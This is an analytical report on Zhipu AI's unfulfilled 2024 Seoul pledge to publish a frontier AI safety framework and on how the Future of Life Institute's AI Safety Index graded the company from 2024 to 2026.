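# Zhipu AI's Seoul safety commitments and its AI Safety Index grades, 2024 to 2026

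## Zhipu AI, safety frameworks and how the AI Safety Index grades companies

Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, is a Chinese developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests for, at what level a risk becomes intolerable, and what the company will do if a risk reaches that level. Two years later, Zhipu had still not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in the index and gave Zhipu an overall D-minus in the July 2026 edition.

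A letter grade like that is hard to interpret without knowing how the index combines several reviewers' opinions, which the scorecard does not make obvious.

### The company

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, TechCentral reported. Its backers include the Chinese technology groups Tencent and Alibaba, and Alibaba's cloud business is also in the index. Zhipu was incorporated on 11 June 2019, according to Zawya's company profile, *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*.

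Zhipu's main products are the GLM models, short for General Language Model. It releases its leading GLM models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and retrain it. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can later add a filter or withdraw the model, but Zhipu cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. Testing for severe risks therefore has to happen before release to do much good. The models are capable enough for this testing to matter. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time.

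The company was known outside China as Zhipu AI until July 2025, when it adopted the brand name Z.ai for foreign markets. The South China Morning Post gave its official English name as Knowledge Atlas Technology in a report on the share sale that preceded its stock-market listing. The chairman, Liu (2026), announced in *Change of the English Name of the Company* that Hong Kong's companies registrar had confirmed a new legal English name, Z.AI Co., Ltd., on 8 July 2026. The English stock name changed on 17 July. The Chinese legal name and Chinese stock name did not change, and both still include "Zhipu". The index's scorecards list the company as Z.ai.

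On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding eleven Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US suppliers may sell to only with a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities* (2025) lists Zhipu among them under its romanised Chinese name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. The rule took effect on 16 January with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse licences by default. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), ten of the eleven were added because they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research.

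Zhipu rejected this, saying the decision lacked a factual basis, as Cash (2025) reported in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. In the full statement, which Geopolitechs (2025) published in English, Zhipu added that the listing would not materially affect its business and that it would stay active in AI worldwide while "adhering to the highest safety standards". In 2026 the institute added an indicator on the military use of AI to the index, and its report notes both the US allegations of military ties against leading Chinese firms and Zhipu's denial.

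Zhipu went public a year after the export listing. It filed its plans in December 2025 and claimed it would be the world's first publicly listed foundation-model company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025). (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers use to build other products.) The shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the code 2513. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* put the gross proceeds at over HK$4.3 billion (US$552 million) and the company's value at the end of the first day at HK$57.5 billion. Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the net proceeds on research and development.

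### What a safety framework is

A safety framework sets out which results from a new model would worry a company and what the company commits to do about them. The company writes it before anyone knows how the model will perform. The central element is the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

In an invented example, a company writes that before each release its testers will count how many of 20 simulated corporate networks the new model breaks into without human help. If the count reaches five, the company will keep the weights private and sell access only to customers it has vetted. If the count reaches fifteen, it will stop training more capable models until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work.

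An outsider can hold a company to a rule of this kind. If the model breaks into eight networks and the company publishes the weights anyway, the company has broken the rule. Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards where cyber risks are significant", because the company alone decides what counts as appropriate and significant.

A full framework covers more than thresholds. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks on four indicators, which it borrows from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents itself:

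- risk identification, or how systematically the company looks for dangers, for instance by reviewing the literature and having testers attack its own models;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which is where the thresholds belong;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work;
- risk governance: who inside the company owns each risk, who oversees that person independently, and what the company discloses.

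A published framework may do little to constrain a company's decisions. In the July 2026 edition, the institute complained that the frameworks of leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It wrote that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, which leaves the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company without any framework may still test its models carefully, but outsiders then have no stated standard for judging the results.

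### Domains, evidence and reviewers

The index has had four editions, published at the end of 2024, in July and December 2025, and in July 2026. The first covered six companies and the fourth covers nine. The institute chose the nine based on model performance on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, continued investment in frontier systems, and regional spread, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

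Each edition of the AI Safety Index divides a company's conduct into six domains. Each domain consists of indicators, which are single items of evidence. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of the current flagship models, including dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm), and checks by outsiders |
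| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards and user privacy, the company's record on incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human capabilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
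| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, conduct towards regulators |

A missing safety framework therefore affects a company's assessment in two domains. The Safety Frameworks domain is entirely about such frameworks, and Information Sharing includes adherence to the Seoul commitments as one of its ten indicators.

The evidence comes mostly from public material: model documentation, research papers, policies, benchmark results, interviews and press reports. The Future of Life Institute also sends each company a survey to fill the gaps. The 2026 version had 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, and went out on 20 April. Zhipu answered it, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but the other four companies did not.

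Institute staff then arrange all of this in grading sheets, one set for each domain. For each indicator, the sheets list its scope, the reason for including it and the findings on each company. They also briefly describe Chinese regulation, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where voluntary self-governance and public documentation count for more. Evidence collection stopped on 3 June 2026, so GLM-5.2, released later that month, did not affect Zhipu's July grade.

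Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in 2026, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Not every reviewer grades every domain. For each domain they grade, reviewers read the sheet and give each company a single letter, judged against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies. They do not score the indicators one by one, and the institute sets no weights among them, so one reviewer may treat a missing framework as decisive under Information Sharing while another barely counts it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much a particular omission lowered a company's grade.

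The institute acknowledges that because it relies on public evidence and companies control what they disclose, it is difficult to tell whether a company does little or just doesn't report what it does. The institute also can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. The difficulty is smaller under Current Harms, where outside researchers can run benchmarks on a model regardless of what its developer publishes.

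### From letters to a score

The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades for each domain into numbers and averages them, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

The numbers come from the US grade-point system. The institute prints the top of the scale (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-) and the 0 for an F, and the values in between follow from the same steps. At the lower end, where Zhipu's grades lie, they are:

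| Letter | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The institute describes these values as grade boundaries, and its published scores show that it rounds down an average that falls between two of them. xAI's 0.65 in July 2026 was an F because a D- starts at 0.7, and Anthropic's 2.66 was a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) follows the same rule, giving Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 a D- rather than a D.

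Each letter grade therefore covers a range of scores. A D- is any score from 0.7 up to but not including 1.0, and an F is any score below 0.7. If four reviewers grade a domain and give it two Fs, a D- and a D, the average is 0.43 and the scorecard shows an F, even though half the reviewers gave a higher grade.

Zhipu's result of July 2026 shows what follows from this. The table gives the range behind each of its six domain letters.

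| Domain | Zhipu's letter | Lower limit | Upper limit (not included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current Harms | C- | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Existential Safety | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Governance and Accountability | F | 0 | 0.7 |
| Information Sharing | D | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 1.07 |

Zhipu's published score of 0.88, a D-, is consistent with its six domain letters. Each letter covers a range of domain scores, and 0.88 falls between the average of the ranges' lower ends and the average of their upper ends. Averaging the letters at face value instead gives 0.57, which would be an F. The published scores of the other eight companies are consistent with their letters in the same way.

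The figures also show that the institute rounds down each domain grade as well as the overall grade. If it rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, an F would mean at most 0.35 and a C- at most 1.85, so Zhipu's six domain scores could average at most 0.82.

In at least two of the three domains where Zhipu got an F, some reviewer gave it a better grade. Its overall score of 0.88 means that the six domain scores add up to about 5.3. The three domains with better letters account for at most 4.3 of that, which leaves at least about 1 point for the three F domains. Each F domain scored below 0.7, so at least two of them must have scored above zero.

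## What Zhipu promised at Seoul in May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, agreed to the same short text. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has an opening paragraph, eight numbered commitments grouped under three "outcomes", and closing definitions (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

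Safety frameworks already existed by then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, summarized the Seoul text as a promise to write "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its framework. It cited such documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Zhipu had three examples to work from.

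### The eight commitments

Five of the eight commitments fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

Commitment I is to assess those risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside tests, again as appropriate.

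Under commitment II, a company sets out thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. It then checks whether a model has crossed them and monitors how close it is. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of when its models would pose an intolerable risk.

Commitment III is to describe how the company will choose and apply safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, to keep risks within the thresholds.

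Commitment IV requires the company to set out in advance what it will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. It may continue development and deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because Zhipu's models have open weights, it has to make that decision before releasing them.

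Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to do all this, including better ways of judging whether safeguards are adequate.

Commitment VI is the only one under the second outcome, accountability. Under it, companies will adhere to commitments I to V, maintain internal governance arrangements, and assign people and resources to the work.

The third outcome is transparency. In commitment VII, the company promises to tell the public how it is implementing commitments I to VI, except for sensitive information. In commitment VIII, it promises to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so it could comply by explaining that they play no part.

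In the opening paragraph, the companies also promise to adopt practices such as having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, encouraging third parties to report vulnerabilities, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) treats thresholds as central to the Seoul commitments. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts the Seoul text on this point with the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024, which are otherwise very similar.

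### What Zhipu had to publish, and by when

In the opening paragraph, before the numbered commitments, the companies promise to show how they have met them "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the next AI summit, in France.

The text gives no calendar date. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said that the French summit would take place in early 2025 and that each company without a framework would publish one. A second UK release at the close of the Seoul meeting, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, repeated this. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so Zhipu had almost nine months.

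The opening paragraph does not list what a framework must contain, but commitment VIII refers to the "safety framework (as described under I-VI)". A complete framework would therefore cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, the procedure for a crossed threshold, continued investment and internal responsibility. A general statement of safety principles would not have been enough. The law firm Freshfields also understood the deadline to include the thresholds, writing in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that each company had agreed to release details of them before the French summit.

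The commitments do not define "severe risks", so each company decides which dangers to cover. They also do not limit how high a threshold may be. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A company may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. The only general test is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

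Companies should consult "trusted actors" about their thresholds, including their home governments as appropriate. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. Freshfields noted that China was not among them, so Zhipu could not expect its own government to provide a common standard from that process.

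The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders could argue that its models fall outside the pledge. That might excuse it from assessing a particular weak model, but it is a poor reason to publish no framework, because the opening paragraph places that duty on the named companies and refers to "their frontier AI models and systems", a description Zhipu accepted by signing.

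### What outsiders can check

Some of the commitments concern documents, some concern conduct inside the company, and most concern both. Outsiders can check whether a document has been published, but they can judge internal conduct only if the company discloses it.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What depends on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Whether the company has published test results | Whether it ran other tests, and whether it ran them before release |
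| II. Thresholds | Whether they are public, explained and measurable | How close unreleased models come to them |
| III. Safeguards | Whether the plan is public, and how well safeguards on a released model hold up | Security of unreleased weights |
| IV. Halting | Whether the procedure is public, and whether a released model exceeds a published threshold | Whether the company has ever delayed or stopped a model |
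| V. Investment | Published safety research | Budgets and staff |
| VI. Internal governance | Whether the company names who is responsible | Whether those people have the authority and resources they need |
| VII. Public transparency | What the company has made public | What it has withheld, and what it has told its government |
| VIII. Outside actors | Whether the company has explained their role | How much influence they had |

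The publication of a framework is the easiest commitment to verify. Anyone can look for the document on the day of the deadline, without technical skill or access to the company.

The promise not to deploy a dangerous model matters more and is much harder to verify. If a company has never announced that it abandoned a model for safety reasons, it may have done so without saying so, or it may never have built a model that crossed its thresholds.

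Open weights let outside researchers measure a GLM model's capabilities themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But without a published threshold for cyberattack capability, they cannot tell whether releasing the model was consistent with Zhipu's Seoul commitments.

A company could meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a fairly weak safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments so vague that readers would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

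### The exception for sensitive information

Zhipu could argue that the text allowed it to keep its framework private. Under commitment VII, companies provide public transparency "except insofar as" this would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. In *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly described the commitment as limited and wrote that companies would not have to provide any information that met these conditions.

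The wording does not support withholding an entire framework. The exception applies to transparency about how a company implements commitments I to VI, but the duty to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph, which contains no exception. The words "insofar as" also limit what a company may withhold to the parts that would do the harm. A company worried about giving instructions to weapon-makers could omit the details of its biological tests and still publish the capability level at which it would stop.

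Under the next sentence of commitment VII, companies should still share "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" with trusted actors, such as their home governments. This wording also implies that a less detailed public account already exists. Under commitment VIII, which has no exception of its own, companies should explain publicly how outsiders help to judge whether the framework is adequate. It would be odd to explain this if no outsider could read the framework.

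The exception in commitment VII probably also applies to what goes into the framework, because the framework is supposed to show how a company has met the commitments, and VII is one of them. That would justify gaps, perhaps large ones, in a published framework. But to justify publishing nothing, a company would have to claim that every part of the document was too sensitive, including the names of the risks it tests for and the job title of the person responsible.

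That claim is harder to believe because other developers, which also have commercial secrets to protect, have published such policies. METR later counted twelve that had done so, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks.

Because of the exception, the public might never learn whether Zhipu gave the Chinese government a detailed account of its thresholds and tests, which is what commitment VII asks for when information is too sensitive to publish. Even if Zhipu did so, its commitment to publish a framework would still apply.

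Under the opening paragraph, companies may also change their approach as the science develops. They promise to disclose any such change, including a change of mind about thresholds, and give their reasons in public updates.

### Who signed, and what is known of Zhipu's reasons

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company.

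The British government added names to the list on 7 February 2025, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified the newcomers as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian developer Magic and two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese. The newcomers joined on the Friday before the Paris summit opened and had a weekend to meet the deadline, which Zhipu had known about since May 2024.

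The organisers' reasons for wanting Chinese signatories are clearer than Zhipu's reasons for agreeing. Singer reports that the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought an international agreement would need support from the second most important country for frontier AI. Only Zhipu signed, though Singer adds that the others did not necessarily lack interest. The UK government highlighted the result, describing the signatories as including companies from "the world's two biggest AI powers".

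Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the same press release that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) brings "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and that it was imperative to prioritise measures that align AI systems with human values. He did not mention thresholds or a framework, or give a reason for signing. Some other executives were more specific. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju referred to the framework her company had adopted the year before.

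No fuller public explanation from Zhipu is known. The start-up was seeking customers abroad and may well have liked appearing beside Google and OpenAI on a government list, but that is a guess. There is also no public account of whether the Chinese government encouraged Zhipu to sign or merely allowed it to. At Seoul, the G7, the EU, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed the companies' pledge with a declaration of their own, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*. China was not among them, though it had joined the Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on AI risks, in November 2023.

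Two Chinese researchers commented in the British press release. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University welcomed the pledge as a step towards public transparency. Yi Zeng, who was one of the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers in 2026, said that the commitments should "be supported for actions" as well as welcomed in principle. He thought the core was assessing risk across a model's whole life and setting thresholds.

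### A voluntary pledge

The text describes the commitments as voluntary. It names no body to receive the frameworks, judge whether they are adequate or ask a late company for an explanation. It also sets no penalties, so a company that publishes nothing keeps its place on the list of signatories. The two host governments announced the pledge but took on no role in enforcing it.

In the UK government's release, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

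There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet provided that access, as Computer Weekly noted.

The pledge has no enforcement body, so it relies on reputation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected it to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, however, people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and noticed only which companies had one. Even that much attention would be enough to identify a signatory without a framework.

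## The first grade, December 2024

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), on 11 December 2024, two months before the Seoul deadline. Zhipu came fourth of six companies, with a D and a score of 1.11. Anthropic led with a C (2.13), ahead of Google DeepMind (D+, 1.55) and OpenAI (D+, 1.32). xAI came fifth with a D- (0.75) and Meta last with an F (0.65).

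This edition had 42 indicators, and the institute published a score as well as a letter for every domain.

| Domain | Zhipu's letter | Zhipu's score | Rank among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ | 1.55 | 4th |
| Current Harms | D+ | 1.50 | 4th |
| Safety Frameworks | F | 0.35 | joint 4th (last) |
| Existential Safety Strategy | F | 0 | 6th |
| Governance and Accountability | D | 1.18 | 4th |
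| Transparency and Communication | C | 2.17 | 2nd |

The six scores average 1.125, not 1.11. The Future of Life Institute does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the letter grade. When it reissued the report in May 2025 with a correction about carbon offsets, it did not change the scorecard.

### An F for a framework that was not yet due

All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments. By 27 November 2024, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. The grading sheet compares those three frameworks over several pages, with no column for Zhipu. It told reviewers only that Zhipu had signed, that signatories had until the Paris summit to publish theirs, and that the missing frameworks were "still in development".

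The institute gave a source for that last point only in xAI's case. xAI had reported that it was drafting a framework and had already set two thresholds for restricting deployment, one for expert-level virology knowledge and one for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Zhipu's published survey answers do not mention a draft. The claim that Zhipu was working on one seems to be based on its promise at Seoul to write one.

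Reviewers had a rough rubric for each domain. In this one, a D meant that a company's framework "might protect society" or was still in development. An F meant that the company had no plan to write a framework, or that its framework could not prevent unacceptable risks. A reviewer who believed Zhipu's promise could therefore give it a D.

Between four and seven reviewers graded each domain, and with that many graders, Zhipu's score of 0.35 can only be the average of equal numbers of D-minuses and Fs. So half the reviewers gave Zhipu slight credit for a framework it still had time to publish, and the rest gave it none. Meta and xAI also scored 0.35, which suggests that xAI gained nothing by describing its draft.

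The institute wrote that the reviewers "could only assess the frameworks of those three companies" and did not accuse Zhipu of breaking its promise. The scorecard has no such note, so a reader who saw only the F could easily have concluded that Zhipu was already late.

Publishing a framework would not have helped Zhipu's overall grade much. Reviewers thought the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks were too thin for outsiders to judge whether they would work, and found that none of the three was specific enough about when a company would pause. OpenAI's framework scored 0.90. The same score would have raised Zhipu's overall result by about 0.09, leaving it at a D.

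### What Zhipu disclosed in the survey

Only Zhipu and xAI filled in that year's 85-question company survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents instead, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute printed the answers in an appendix.

Several questions covered the same topics as the Seoul commitments. When asked about its risk tolerance and any quantitative thresholds, Zhipu gave a content security target of "Zero bottom line leakage, other leakage rate of 0.02%". This presumably means that no output may break the most serious content rules and very few may break the others. The target is measurable, but it applies to what a chatbot tells its users and does not mention weapons or loss of control.

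Zhipu answered "Not convenient to disclose" when asked how capable a model would have to be before the company kept its weights private, restricted fine-tuning (further training by others) or required identity checks on customers. It gave the same answer when asked whether it tests models during training for early signs of catastrophic capabilities, and used the phrase eight times in all. xAI answered the three questions about capability levels by citing its virology and cyberattack thresholds.

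Both companies also left blank the questions about whether they would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high and how they would stop malicious groups from misusing very capable open-source models. The second question matters particularly for a company that publishes weights.

Zhipu gave more detail about its staff. It described its safety team as an "Information Security Center" of 50 people, of whom 48 worked on content security, one monitored networks and one handled regulatory compliance. In another answer it claimed to have 50 cybersecurity experts. These are probably the same people, in which case almost none of them worked on cybersecurity in the usual sense.

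Zhipu also said it notified the authorities of large upcoming training runs and, before deploying a model, gave them its risk assessments, details of all safety evaluations and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It did not share assessments made before training. The only public evidence for these disclosures was Zhipu's own account. If that account is accurate, Zhipu was giving officials, presumably Chinese ones, some of the detailed information that companies should share with trusted actors under the Seoul text.

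### Risk Assessment and Current Harms

Under Risk Assessment, the sheet credits Zhipu with testing GLM-4, its flagship at the time, for cyberattack capability and manipulation. Zhipu had not tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, or tested it for autonomy or scheming. It also had not tested a version without safety training, which would show what the model can do if someone removes its safeguards. In the survey, Zhipu said it had consulted leading experts for more than 200 hours on manipulation and political influence, but not at all on biological or chemical weapons.

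The other entries in Zhipu's favour came from the survey. Zhipu said that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training, consulted independent experts through a Delphi process (repeated rounds of estimates) and had used an outside company, Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology, to test for dangerous capabilities. It offered no rewards to people who reported model vulnerabilities. The published summary of the reviewers' opinions describes Zhipu's efforts only as "less comprehensive" than those of the leading companies.

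Reviewers had one benchmark result for Zhipu under Current Harms. On TrustLLM, which measures qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy, GLM-4-Plus averaged 0.696 out of 1, the lowest of the six companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 0.757. Zhipu's model did better on the safety part, scoring 0.755, which was slightly above xAI's score and close to Anthropic's 0.761.

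The sheet had no results for Zhipu on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, or on either of two measures of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The institute nevertheless listed as a key finding that all the flagship models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Hardin (2024) repeated this in the press release, *AI Safety Index Released*. The published evidence does not support this finding for Zhipu or xAI.

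Reviewers credited Zhipu with not training on users' conversations by default, a practice it shared only with Anthropic. Both this information and Zhipu's claim that it watermarks everything its models generate came from the survey. The institute could find no public documentation of the watermarks.

### Existential safety and governance

Zhipu scored 0 for Existential Safety Strategy because every reviewer who graded the domain gave it an F. Zhipu aimed to build artificial general intelligence but had published no strategy for controlling it, and it did not supply one when asked for its plan in the survey. The sheet lists one English-language paper under safety research, on Zhipu's use of human feedback to train its models.

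The governance evidence was more mixed. Zhipu was an ordinary for-profit company with no independent board members. It reported having a risk committee of a director, the chief executive and a vice-president, crisis training for the board, and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. It also said it had no internal body to review decisions to deploy highly capable models, and no internal audit team for risk management. Reviewers noted that Zhipu complied with Chinese AI regulations and shared risk data with the authorities, but found its governance "limited in scope and transparency".

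### Why Zhipu finished ahead of Meta

Neither company had published a framework and both scored 0.35 in that domain, so the lack of one did not affect their order. Most of the gap between their scores came from Transparency and Communication.

| Domain | Zhipu | Meta | Zhipu's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Current Harms | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
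| Existential Safety Strategy | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Transparency and Communication | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 |

Nearly four-fifths of Zhipu's net lead came from the Transparency and Communication domain, which had more to do with politics than with published documents. Under the rubric, a company earned an F if it actively tried to block safety regulation and disparaged concerns about catastrophic risk. To earn a C, it had to be moderately transparent and acknowledge that catastrophe was possible.

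Meta had lobbied against SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, and against parts of the EU's AI Act. Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had called fears of existential risk "preposterously ridiculous". The sheet had no information on lobbying by Zhipu. But it recorded that Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed a statement in 2024 warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and that its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed a similar one.

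Meta was well ahead of Zhipu on documentation. The sheet cites 18 pages of safety evaluations in Meta's paper on Llama 3, its flagship model family, and a separate 35-page study of cyber risks. It cites a single page for Zhipu. Meta's Llama 2 scored 60 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks 100 items of disclosure. That was the highest of the four company scores in the sheet, and Zhipu had no score. Meta's zero for transparency is hard to explain unless reviewers gave far more weight to its lobbying and public statements than to its documentation.

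Companies that did not engage with the survey also lost marks in this domain. The institute described the penalty in one place as "one grade step" and in another as "one grade point", so it could have been anything from about a third of a point to a whole point. Even if Meta lost a whole point, restoring it would raise its overall score only to about 0.8, well below Zhipu's 1.11. The penalty could explain Meta's F, since 0.7 was enough for a D-, but not why Meta ranked below Zhipu.

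Some of the smaller gap in Current Harms is due to open weights. Reviewers criticised Meta for releasing the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, because malicious users could easily remove its safeguards. Zhipu had then released the weights of only smaller models, such as GLM-4 9B. It has since begun releasing those of its leading models too, so it no longer has this advantage over Meta.

### Limits of the comparison

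The institute acknowledged that the index did not cover every aspect of responsible development. The institute left out precautions when it could not find enough evidence to distinguish between companies, and it warned that the quality of dangerous-capability evaluations might vary between companies. A "yes" in the sheet meant that a company had run some test in that area, regardless of the test's quality.

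Most of the evidence was public, and there was less of it on Zhipu. The sheets have no information on the company for at least seven of the 42 indicators. Missing information could raise a grade as well as lower it. Under military applications, reviewers read about Meta's work with defence contractors and about Chinese military researchers using Llama, but the entry for Zhipu was blank. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List five weeks later.

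The survey filled some gaps with unchecked claims. The Future of Life Institute wanted the index to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims", but reviewers had only Zhipu's own answers about its risk committee, whistleblower channel and reports to government.

The institute said it included Zhipu to make the index representative of leading companies worldwide, but it wrote little about comparing a Chinese company with Western ones. None of the seven reviewers worked in China, and the sheets lacked the background on Chinese regulation that reviewers had in 2026. The only two laws listed under lobbying were Californian and European, so reviewers had little basis for judging a company that dealt mainly with Chinese regulators.

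The institute told reviewers that it would add a small bonus for xAI and Zhipu because they were smaller companies with less capable models. It then dropped the idea "for the sake of simplicity" and said that this made no difference to the ranking. However, it described the bonus in the report as a third of a point, which would have lifted Zhipu to 1.44, above OpenAI. The grading instructions set the bonus at a third of a grade step, or roughly 0.1, which would have left Zhipu in fourth place.

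## The missed deadline and what Zhipu has published instead

Zhipu had not published a safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR still counted it among the signatories without one in March and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported the same in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. No framework is known to have been published since.

Zhipu joined a set of Chinese safety commitments two months before the deadline and has described its models in long technical reports. Some of this material overlaps with what a framework should contain, so readers can check it against the Seoul text.

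### The signatories without a framework

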